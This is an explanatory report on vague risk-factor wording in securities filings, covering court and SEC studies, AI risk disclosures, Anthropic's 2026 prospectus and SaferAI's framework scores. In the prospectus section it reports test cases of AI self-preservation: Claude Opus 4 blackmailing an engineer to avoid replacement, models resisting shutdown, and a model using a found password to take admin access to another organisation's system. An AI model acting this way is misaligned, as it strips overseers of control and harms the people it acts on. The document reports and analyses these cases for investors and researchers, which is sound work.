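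The readers also differ. People on a recruitment website may resemble small investors, whom the SEC wants to protect, but professional investors do much of the trading that sets prices. Professionals may already know who a company's competitors are, in which case naming those competitors adds nothing. That would explain why names had no significant effect on prices, but Arikan's fictional names affected people who had never heard of the companies.

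The experiments can also help interpret the market results. Yoo and Tan found that specific details make investors more willing to invest in some cases and less willing in others. If this holds in the market, the effects on share prices would partly cancel out in an average across thousands of companies. Measuring the size of price changes and ignoring their direction, as Hope and colleagues did, is then a sensible way to test whether investors noticed the details at all.

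Neither kind of study gives managers much reason to be specific about a threat. The clearest benefit in the experiments, a smaller loss of credibility, comes only if the threat materialises. If the chance of that is 5% a year, a manager who names the threat may discourage some investors today in return for some protection that will be needed about once in 20 years, perhaps by a successor. In Kellogg Insight, Danqi Hu, one of Hope's co-authors, describes specificity as a trade-off for companies. Any protection that broad wording gives in court would be a further reason to say little.

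## How courts and the SEC judge risk wording

How much protection a company gets from broad warnings depends mainly on the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Congress was concerned that shareholder lawsuits discouraged managers from giving investors forecasts, so it created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements. Judges are supposed to reject boilerplate when they decide whether a company's warnings earn that protection, and SEC staff are supposed to do the same when they review the risk factors in company filings.

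### The safe harbor

Suppose a company forecasts that sales will grow by 10%, sales grow by 2%, the share price falls and shareholders sue. The safe harbor gives the company two separate defences, called prongs. The first protects a forecast that came with "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors that could cause actual results to differ materially" (statutory text reprinted in Insights (2016), a newsletter for securities lawyers). If the warnings fall short, the second still protects the company unless the shareholders prove that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false.

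The company would much rather win by showing that its warnings were adequate. A judge who agrees usually dismisses the claim at the start, without asking what the managers believed. If the case depends on what they knew, it may reach discovery, where the company has to hand over internal documents. Discovery is expensive even for a company that eventually wins.

Congress did not define "meaningful". The legislators who settled the final text wrote in their report that boilerplate would not be enough and that companies should list only important factors, and the SEC has given similar advice. But neither Congress nor the SEC gave a test for telling a meaningful warning from a generic one, so judges decide case by case.

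### The reasons judges gave

In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (draft 2018, published 2021), Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu examined how judges assess companies' risk warnings. They read more than 500 opinions from 1996 to 2015 in which a judge decided whether to dismiss a lawsuit over forward-looking statements. In 409 of them, the judge ruled explicitly on the company's warnings, finding them adequate in 264 and inadequate in 145. The draft includes a count of the reasons for these rulings, and some judges gave more than one.

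| Why the warnings were adequate | Times cited | Why they were inadequate | Times cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| They met the duty to warn of risks that could change the results | 94 | They left out a material risk | 51 |
| They were specific to the company | 57 | They left out important facts, which made them misleading | 46 |
| They covered the risk that came true | 56 | No warning came with the forecast | 35 |
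| No clear explanation | 47 | They were too vague or generic | 35 |
| They were long or numerous | 30 | The "risk" was already happening | 20 |
| They resembled wording that earlier courts had accepted | 13 | Other | 12 |
| Other | 12 | | |

Judges sometimes penalise boilerplate, but they objected to vagueness in only about a quarter of the unfavourable rulings. They objected more often to omissions, and a long list of broad warnings is a good defence against that objection. One judge who dismissed a suit against Motorola noted that the company's risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another accepted the warnings of Fusion-io, a maker of computer storage, because they were "virtually identical to language approved by the Ninth Circuit", the federal appeals court for the western states. Following precedent this way is sensible, but it rewards a company for using another company's words.

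### Longer and vaguer sections did better

Cazier and his co-authors then tested whether the wording of a whole risk factor section was related to the ruling. They could do this only for lawsuits filed after the SEC introduced Item 1A. Of 328 such suits, they kept the 144 that had complete data, concerned forward-looking statements and included a ruling on the warnings.

They measured three features of each section:

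- **Length** is the number of words, compared with the company whose business description was most similar.
- **Specificity** is Hope and colleagues' count of names and figures per word, compared with the same company.
- **Standardisation** is the share of words in sentences that use three-word phrases common in the industry. A phrase counted if between 10% and 90% of the industry's risk factor sections contained it.

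Courts were less likely to rule a section "inadequate" if it was longer or less specific. Moving from the bottom quarter to the top quarter by length, from about 31% shorter than a peer's section to about 63% longer, lowered the chance of that ruling by 7.6 percentage points. The equivalent move towards vaguer wording, about 12 fewer names and figures per 1,000 words, lowered it by 13.7 points. (The draft uses "percent", but percentage points fit its other estimates better.) Standardisation had no significant effect in court.

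Over the whole period from 1996, the odds that a judge dismissed a suit were about 86% lower if the warnings were ruled inadequate. The two rulings are not independent, since judges often dismiss suits because the warnings were adequate.

The sizes of the effects are much less certain than their direction. The model used to estimate them also controls for industry, year, court circuit and 20 topics, which is a lot to estimate from 144 lawsuits. The researchers worried about overfitting, meaning that a model with so many controls can fit the quirks of its sample. They also counted some lawsuits more than once, because shareholders had sued over several years of reports. But both results remained statistically significant without the topic controls.

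The findings are compatible with judges' praise for specific warnings, because a judge may care mainly about the paragraph on the risk that came true, while a word count covers every paragraph. If that paragraph is detailed and the other 50 are generic, the company can win in court and still get a low specificity score.

Names mattered more than figures in this result, but Hope and colleagues found the opposite for share prices. If both findings hold, a company could give investors the figures they use and leave out the names associated with unfavourable rulings. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

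### What the court sample leaves out

The sample can include only companies that shareholders sued, which could distort the comparison. Suppose 100 companies with specific warnings and 100 with generic ones all miss their forecasts. Of the companies with specific warnings, 80 had described exactly what went wrong, so nobody sues them. Shareholders sue the other 20, and judges find the warnings inadequate in 10 cases. Shareholders also sue 60 of the companies with generic warnings, and judges find the warnings inadequate in 20 cases. Specific warnings would then look worse in the sample, with 50% found inadequate compared with about 33% of generic ones, even though shareholders sued fewer of the companies that used them.

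Among all companies that missed their forecasts, 10% of those with specific warnings received an unfavourable ruling, compared with 20% of those with generic warnings. Specific wording was therefore the safer choice. A study of court rulings alone would have shown the opposite, because specific warnings fail in half of those rulings and generic ones in a third.

The study could also be biased in the opposite direction. If shareholders' lawyers sue companies with broad warnings only when they have unusually strong evidence, that evidence will make those companies lose more often, and the study will understate how well broad warnings protect them. Cazier and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation may not be causal, since sections with more boilerplate may also be better in unmeasured ways.

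A company's lawyers see the same rulings and may not make these allowances. The published version of the study also finds that when a judge accepts a company's wording, other companies in its industry borrow that wording more often, and that they lengthen their own risk sections in response to judges' assessments. So the belief that broad, long warnings are safer can spread even if it is wrong.

In a Supreme Court brief supporting Facebook, the Washington Legal Foundation (2024), a free-market legal group, cited both this study and Hope and colleagues' work on the benefits of specific wording.

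### What draws a letter from the SEC

SEC staff review each public company's filings at least once every three years. Cazier and his co-authors read a random sample of 200 staff letters about risk factors, which contained 280 comments. Staff most often asked for more specific information (84 times). They asked for a clearer or fuller explanation 83 times and for the removal of qualifying language 40 times. They asked companies to add a risk factor 57 times and to remove one only 7 times. A company that wants to avoid such letters could reasonably conclude that it is safer to list too many risk factors than too few.

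The researchers then checked which of about 33,700 annual reports drew a letter. About 5% received one about risk factors, and moving from the bottom quarter to the top quarter for standardised wording lowered that chance by about half a percentage point, or a tenth of the usual rate. Length made no difference. Vaguer sections received slightly fewer letters when the researchers tested specificity alone, but the difference was no longer significant once they included all three features.

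Only phrases common in the company's own industry had this effect, not those common across all industries. The SEC assigns filings to offices by industry, so a reviewer who has read 40 software companies' risk factors may not notice the forty-first if it looks like the others. That would also explain why staff often ask for specificity but don't single out the least specific companies. They may see how generic a passage is only after something else has caught their attention.

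The SEC does not disclose which reports it reviewed without comment, so some companies may have avoided a letter only because the SEC did not review their filing that year. The result was similar, however, in a sample limited to companies that had received some kind of comment letter. The effect is real but too small to explain much of the boilerplate in 10-Ks.

### Does the threat of lawsuits improve warnings?

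The court results suggest that fear of lawsuits makes warnings vaguer. But Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, found that before 2005, companies at greater risk of a lawsuit described more risks, changed the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably than companies at lower risk. Investors also learned more from their warnings about how risky the company was. At that time, companies could choose whether to include risk factors in their annual reports.

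These differences narrowed after the SEC made risk factors compulsory, because companies at low risk of a lawsuit improved theirs and the warnings of high-risk companies no longer stood out as more informative. Nelson and Pritchard conclude that voluntary disclosure is not a substitute for a rule that covers every company. Their result fits Kartik's model better than it fits the liability explanation, but companies that are often sued may also have had more to report.

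Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about readability in *Bogging Down Investors*. They studied a change in the risk of lawsuits in the Ninth Circuit and found that reports became easier to read where the risk fell. Companies there also made fewer negative statements about the future, especially about risks, apparently because they worried less about having enough cautionary language. Following companies through a legal change isolates the effect of lawsuits better than comparing companies that differ in many other ways, so this result deserves more weight as evidence of cause. But the study covers financial reports in general, and a risk factor section can be readable and still apply to any company.

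Even generic warnings may encourage companies to disclose more useful information. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) summarises research on companies that began describing their risks only when the SEC required it. They issued more forward-looking statements afterwards, and the researchers think this was because managers felt safer from lawsuits. If some of those statements were earnings forecasts, investors could check them much more easily than the warnings.

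### When "could" is misleading

The one way to show in court that a "could" warning is misleading is to prove that the event had already happened. Judges gave this reason in 20 of the 145 unfavourable rulings that Cazier and his co-authors counted. The safe harbor protects statements about the future, but not the implied claim that the event has not happened yet.

A shareholder suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, helped shape the law on risk disclosure. In March 2018 Google discovered that a software fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers. Alphabet did not tell investors. In its next two quarterly reports, it referred them to the risk factors in its last annual report, which warned about privacy and security failures. It stated that there had been no material changes. The fault became public that October. A trial judge dismissed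 the suit, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed much of it to proceed, holding that describing risks only as possibilities can mislead investors if some have already materialised. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business and reputation. Shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained such data. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to its business, which had not yet occurred. In 2023 a majority of a Ninth Circuit panel held that the warning could still be misleading, because Facebook had presented the improper access itself as hypothetical. One judge disagreed on this point, reasoning that a warning of future harm is not false if the harm has not yet happened.

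The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. That left the Ninth Circuit's rule in place for California and other western states, where many technology companies are based. The Sixth Circuit had taken a different view in a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands. It treated risk warnings as statements about the future that would not lead a reasonable investor to infer anything about the present. The same warning that something "could" happen may therefore be grounds for a lawsuit in the Ninth Circuit but not in the Sixth.

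Both Ninth Circuit rulings came before trial, when judges assume that the shareholders' factual allegations are true and decide only whether the case can go ahead, so neither ruling established that the company had misled anyone.

Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, only someone who knows what had happened inside the company when it filed the report can check a warning. Outsiders usually find out from a journalist, a whistleblower or a regulator, often years later. Drafters can also get around the rule by adding a few words. "We have experienced, and may again experience, unauthorised access to our data" is accurate for almost any large company, whether the past incident was a single stolen password or the loss of every customer's records. The rule gives companies a reason to admit that something has happened, but a sentence like this does not tell investors how serious it was.

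### The 2020 amendments

The SEC's 2020 amendments changed its risk factor rule in three ways. Companies with long risk factor sections must now include a summary of no more than two pages. They must put generic risks at the end under the heading "general risk factors", though Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* notes that the SEC still discourages them. They must also disclose the "material" factors that make an investment risky, instead of the "most significant" ones.

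The heading is potentially the most useful of the three changes because it makes a company separate general warnings from those specific to its business. An investor who finds a routine sentence about natural disasters outside the general section can fairly ask what makes that risk particular to the company. Replacing "most significant" with "material" is a more doubtful improvement, since "most significant" implies a ranking and so a short list, while a large company could honestly describe 50 risks as material.

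Deloitte and the University of Southern California reviewed the first reports that 439 large companies filed under the new rule (*SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021). SEC chairman Atkins cites that review as showing that many of these companies' risk factor sections became longer. A follow-up covering 440 companies found that the sections had stopped growing by 2023 but had not become shorter (*Risk Factor Length Still Not Decreasing but Holding Stable*, 2023).

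These reviews had no comparison group of companies that stayed under the old rule. The first one covered reports filed between November 2020 and May 2021, when the pandemic had given nearly every company a new risk to disclose. The reviews show that sections did not get shorter after the amendments, but they might have grown even more if the rule had not changed.

### Proposals since 2025

In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, Atkins recalled voting for Item 1A as a commissioner in 2005. He and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night", but he now calls the result "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers".

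Lawyers have found problems with both changes Atkins suggested: the shared list of common risks and the safe harbor for leaving out well-known events. Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* points out that courts applying the safe harbor could disagree about which events are likely to affect "most companies". Labaton's *SEC Risk Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain and Are Certainly Troubling* says a shared list is unlikely to stop companies from writing exhaustive lists of their own, because companies rely on these warnings when shareholders sue.

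That doubt seems well founded. As Atkins described it, the new safe harbor would stop shareholders from suing over a missing generic warning. But a company must also warn of the important factors that could make its forecasts wrong if it wants those warnings to protect the forecasts under the 1995 law. Unless the SEC or Congress also relaxed that condition, a cautious lawyer would probably keep the generic warnings in.

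The SEC was already reviewing all its disclosure rules outside the financial statements. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins asked for public comments by April 2026. In September, National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* predicted a proposal on "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices" that might include risk factors. By late November the SEC had proposed new rules on executive pay and other subjects but no meaningful reform of shareholder lawsuits, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026).

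Two of the SEC's other changes could affect risk wording sooner. In May 2026 it proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with a single half-yearly one. A company that did so would have fewer occasions to say whether its risks had changed, and shareholders would have fewer statements to challenge. Alphabet's disputed statements, for example, were in quarterly reports.

In September 2025 the SEC also stopped objecting to companies that require shareholders to settle securities claims by arbitration. Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, has banned such clauses, but other states may allow them. Arbitrators generally work in private. If many disputes moved to arbitration, courts would publish fewer opinions like those that Cazier and his co-authors read, and it would be harder to learn what counts as a meaningful warning.

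## AI risks in securities filings

The share of US public companies that mentioned artificial intelligence in their risk factors rose from about 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) found this in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* by searching more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies. Over the same period, the SEC was warning companies against "AI-washing" (exaggerating their use of AI) and asking them to describe AI risks specific to their own business.

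### Counting companies that name AI as a risk

The researchers, from Maastricht University, wrote a program to find terms such as "machine learning", "generative" and "chatbot". It found over 110,000 matches in about 50,700 different sentences. They read a random sample of 385 matches, found two that were not about AI, and estimated that at least 98.8% of the matches were genuine. This check could not measure how many passages the program had missed, such as warnings that refer only to "algorithms", so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

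Most of the growth came after 2022, when the share was still about 6%. For 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their business description. Only 7% did the reverse, which leaves about 17% that mentioned it in both. So about three in five companies that named AI as a risk did not mention it when describing their business.

A warning about AI is not necessarily empty when the company uses no AI, since a bank without it can still lose money to fraudsters who use it. But warning about AI is also safer than promoting it, since a company that makes false claims about its AI may face an SEC enforcement action. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the SEC's scrutiny of such claims, known as AI-washing, may help explain the gap.

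A keyword count does not separate useful warnings from useless ones. "Our chatbot gave 900 customers the wrong refund in March" and "AI may adversely affect our results" each count as one sentence about AI. The precision check confirmed only that the matching words referred to AI, not that the sentences described a risk. The researchers read 495 of the sentences from risk factor sections and found that 51 were headings or remarks such as "we use AI".

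### What 50 companies wrote

Those sentences came from the 2024 reports of 50 companies. Ten were the largest listed US technology companies, 20 were chosen at random, and 20 had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without mentioning it in their business description. Two researchers independently sorted the remaining 444 sentences by type of risk and agreed on 82% to 95.5% of them, depending on the category. Companies wrote most about legal risks, such as the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act, and about falling behind competitors.

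None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities in AI models, jobs lost to AI or AI's environmental harm in their 10-Ks. The sample included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and by the end of 2025 METR listed a frontier safety framework from each (Google DeepMind's, in Alphabet's case). A 10-K only has to cover risks that matter to the company or its investors, and some of the 50 warned about criminals misusing AI. Even so, an investor who read only the 10-Ks would not have learned that these five companies were preparing for models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

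The evidence on generic wording is less exact. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that boilerplate was common in all three groups, and that the technology companies tended to blame third parties for harm to society and to describe faults in their own systems hypothetically. Many disclosures also lacked detail on what the company was doing about the risk. But the researchers did not count how often boilerplate or missing detail occurred, and they list the lack of a systematic measure of boilerplate as a limitation. Their study therefore cannot show whether warnings about AI are more generic than warnings about other risks.

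AI risk disclosures vary in whether evidence could contradict them. Meta wrote that there could be "no assurance" that AI would improve its products, a statement no outcome could contradict. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, wrote that neither its sponsor nor the businesses it invests in could "fully validate" how AI tools turn inputs into outputs. This is a factual claim about the present that a successful validation would refute.

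### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, whose main business is frontier AI, made public the S-1 for its planned IPO, which includes a long risk factor section. Reuters had already seen a draft, and Wang and Soni's (2026) *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* compared it with the filing of SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* gives the page counts for the public version.

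| Filing | Pages of risk factors | Pages in total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, draft reported in September | About 80 | 261 (main body) | 31% |
| Anthropic, public version | 93 | 335 | 28% |
| SpaceX | About 38 | 277 (main body) | 14% |

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing has 69,800 words, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). That is more than four times as long as the one in Meta's IPO filing, but the quantum computing company Quantinuum's has 50,400 words and doesn't warn about the end of humanity. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The section's length is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks its products are.

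OpenAI would be a closer comparison than SpaceX, but it filed for an IPO confidentially in June 2026, so investors could not read its risk factors. By late September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signalled that it would not go ahead with the listing, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic's safety documents allow a more direct comparison, because they describe the same risks to a different audience.

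### Models that resist shutdown

In the September draft, Anthropic warned that its models could show "self-preserving behaviors", including attempts to "resist shutdown" and behaviour "resembling blackmail". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* pointed out that the company listed these as possibilities although similar incidents had already been reported.

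Journalists disagree about whether Anthropic admits this in the public version. Mills reports that Anthropic acknowledged such behaviour in AI models generally, including its own, and NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* says that some models have already shown it. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* says the warning concerns future systems and that Anthropic does not allege that Claude behaves this way now. One of the journalists may have misread the filing. Still, the easiest fact to make clear in a risk factor is whether something has already happened, and a lawsuit in the Ninth Circuit can depend on it.

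The safety documents explicitly report blackmail in tests. Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a report of test results) for its Claude 4 models has a section headed "Opportunistic blackmail". In the test, Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that a newer model would soon replace it. In 84% of runs, it threatened to leak private information about the engineer responsible for the replacement, even when told that the newer model would have similar values, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*.

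Fortune (2025) called the test behind the 84% figure "fictional and highly contrived" and noted that it denied the model ethical options, so the figure does not estimate how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. But the result is checkable because it concerns a specific model and situation. Researchers with access to the model could build a similar test and report a different figure.

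In the prospectus, Anthropic mainly describes how such behaviour could hurt the company. It says the behaviour could lead to public concern, regulatory scrutiny, lawsuits and reputational damage, whether or not anyone is harmed. Investors need to know this, but it does not show how often the behaviour occurs or under what conditions.

### Safeguards that fall behind

Anthropic also told investors that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures, and that this could make safety incidents more likely and harm its business. Almost any AI developer could give this warning, and it would remain true no matter how well the safeguards kept up.

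In a risk report from April 2026, Anthropic had been more definite. It judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and believed that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, though it saw an achievable way to do so. Anthropic was saying that its existing rate of progress would not be enough, though not that the safeguards had already fallen behind. This is more useful to an investor than a statement that capabilities "may" outrun safety.

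The safety documents also set out the grounds for such judgments. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about sabotage by AI models into numbered claims, so a critic can say which step fails. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the August edition (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*) highlights the scores on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and an unreleased model 62.8%. In its prospectus, by comparison, Anthropic says that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

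Precise claims can need correcting. Three days after Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, it clarified that it had tested one key component of its monitoring system against deliberate attacks, not the whole system. The prospectus's statement that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful" will never need such a correction, because it is consistent with any outcome.

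The table compares the two kinds of document on both risks. The prospectus column covers the passages that journalists have quoted or described.

| | Prospectus | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| Models named | AI models in general, or "our models" | Claude Opus 4, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 |
| Test results | None | Blackmail in 84% of runs; scores for substituting for researchers |
| Past events | Four models broke into outside systems during tests | Behaviour in described test scenarios |
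| Likelihood | "Could" and "may" | "Very low", in words |
| Commitments | No assurance that safeguards will work | A policy of adding safeguards as models become more capable |

In some respects, the safety documents are no easier to check than the prospectus. "Very low" is as hard to test as any other claim about risk unless the company defines it, and Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of the April report because they could aid misuse or reveal commercial secrets. The prospectus also contains some plain factual claims. Anthropic disclosed in it that one model had used a password it discovered to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, changed the settings and read someone's personal information. In the September draft, Anthropic also stated that models' awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety",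 with no "may" or "could".

Wang and Soni found that the draft omitted how much Anthropic spends on safety research. Anthropic had said elsewhere that month that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week in July. A single week is a small sample, but investors could have compared the figure with those from later years.

### Does the prospectus play down the danger?

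In his review of Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. One sentence quoted by IBTimes UK supports his complaint about the passive voice. In it, Anthropic wrote that concerns about catastrophic risk have been raised "both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators and others.

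Investors cannot learn from that wording who in the company is worried or how worried they are, although both facts were public. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, has estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humanity within a decade. Neither estimate contradicts the "very low" in the April report, which applied only to the company's models at the time. But giving Amodei's estimate would have been far more specific than saying that people have raised concerns.

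Other readers were more favourable. Mills calls the filing "unusually candid", and *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes it as a fair example of its genre, if a little more extreme than most. Anthropic declined to answer the columnist's questions, citing the rules that restrict what companies can say during an IPO. These views are compatible with Mowshowitz's. Including the warning was candid, since few companies have ever told investors that their technology might threaten humanity, but it is still unclear how likely Anthropic thinks that threat is.

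The purpose of a prospectus partly explains this. The State of AI observes that securities law assumes the worst outcome for an investor is financial. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if humanity went extinct. Extinction therefore hardly affects the choice between investments. A smaller disaster matters more to the share price, and Anthropic was more informative about that risk. It warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In that case, the company could have to bear much of the loss itself.

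The risk of lawsuits also encourages companies to give broad warnings. Investors who buy shares in an IPO can sue over a material error or omission in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The safe harbor does not cover IPOs, but under an older doctrine created by judges, courts may still protect forecasts that came with adequate warnings. Anthropic therefore had good reason to mention every serious danger and little reason to attach a probability that a plaintiff could later call too low.

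Anthropic's safety documents have had different readers from its prospectus, mainly researchers and governments that want to see the evidence. Once the company's shares are trading, however, investors who lose money could also sue over misleading statements in a system card or risk report. Anthropic's lawyers would then have a reason to prefer the prospectus's style of wording in those documents too.

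## AI safety frameworks scored against criteria

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, published scores for twelve safety frameworks in December 2025. The highest score was 34%. SaferAI's researchers assessed how firmly and precisely each company had committed itself, whereas METR's earlier comparison of frameworks from the same twelve developers recorded which elements each one contained.

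### How the scoring worked

The researchers adapted their 65 criteria to AI from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them (including its thresholds and risk tolerance), treats them with safeguards, and governs these decisions. Each of the four areas counts for a quarter of the total score.

Every criterion has a checklist. One of those on risk tolerance, for example, asks whether the company states the greatest risk it will accept in each area, even if it only describes a scenario. With twelve frameworks, the researchers had 780 scores to give. They used seven steps:

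| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with few details |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

Discretionary language lowered a score, so "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". On some criteria, a company could make up for discretionary language by letting an outside auditor check what it did.

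One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. They published their reasons for every score, writing more than 100,000 words about roughly 100 pages of frameworks, so a company that disputes a score can find the exact sentence it disagrees with. But nobody independently scored the documents a second time, so we don't know how much two people's scores would have differed.

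The researchers read only the frameworks and excluded system cards and research papers, which may describe something a company did once and then dropped. The scores therefore don't account for good procedures a developer hasn't published or promises it doesn't keep. They also give a company credit for having a rule regardless of its quality, such as a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

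### The results

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
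| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best provisions combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

Small differences in this table mean little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, a scorer could close the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI by raising three of OpenAI's scores from 25% to 50%. Anthropic's lead also depends on its governance score. The average over the other three areas is 33% for OpenAI and 29% for Anthropic.

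G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, would drop from third place to fifth on the same calculation. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. That makes G42's third place less surprising, but it need not mean the scorers were biased, since advisers who know the criteria will naturally write a document that meets them.

The total scores don't measure how checkable a framework is either. Some criteria do directly concern checkability, such as whether a company sets numerical thresholds or says how often it will test its models, but others reward a healthy risk culture or a serious tone from the leadership, which a reader could hardly verify.

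### What the 54% means

The last row of the table scores a hypothetical framework. For each criterion, the researchers took the highest score any company had earned, then calculated the total as usual. For example, if one company scored 90% and 10% on two criteria and another scored 10% and 90%, each would average 50%, but a framework with the better provision from each would score 90%.

Some of the best provisions are simple. Anthropic specified how often it would test its models, by both elapsed time and growth in computing power, and scored 100%. G42 promised yearly external audits of its compliance and scored 90%. Amazon named the encryption standards that protect its models, which helped it get the top score for security measures (74%).

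A company that copied the highest-scoring provision on each of the 65 criteria would triple the median score without inventing anything. This is good evidence that many frameworks are weaker than they need to be, but it is less clear that one company could keep all those promises at once. On 16 of the criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A developer whose models are far from any danger threshold can easily promise strict measures, since it may not have to apply them soon. Taking the highest of the twelve companies' scores on each criterion also tends to inflate the total, because it favors scores that were too generous.

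The gap is widest in governance, where the combined framework would score 75% and the typical company scores 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so an AI company could adopt them now. In risk analysis, even the combined framework would score only 39%, and SaferAI suggests that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

### What readers still cannot check

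Meta scored highest on risk tolerance with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Meta described the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI specified more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

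None of the developers said how likely severe harm would have to be before they stopped. A company could accept a 1 in 10 chance of severe harm, or refuse a 1 in 10 million chance, without contradicting OpenAI's definition. SaferAI's example of a complete tolerance is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Outsiders could not observe whether a developer was within that limit, but they could at least ask for evidence that it was.

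The companies were no more exact about their safeguards against misuse. None set a measurable target, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). Most also set a threshold at "meaningful" help to an attacker without defining "meaningful."

METR found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, but SaferAI gave no company more than 50% for its promise to stop. Many of these provisions use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Four companies reached 50%. OpenAI said it would halt development at its Critical threshold but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Meta clearly promised to stop if its safeguards failed. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". SaferAI gave xAI and Meta the same score, which seems inconsistent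 with its rule that discretionary language should earn less.

Companies often promise safeguards without saying what they will be. Anthropic described the protections for its less capable models in detail, but for the next level it mostly described what the protections should achieve. Google DeepMind listed measures that it "may include", and OpenAI listed "potential safeguards". The companies were more specific about protecting model weights from theft, where they could draw on ordinary cybersecurity. They were least specific about models that might escape human control, where the median score was 6%. A developer cannot describe a safeguard that researchers have not yet invented, but without that description readers cannot judge whether the developer is prepared.

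All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. They could make that promise without any new science, so immature science does not excuse this gap.

### Promises that depend on competitors

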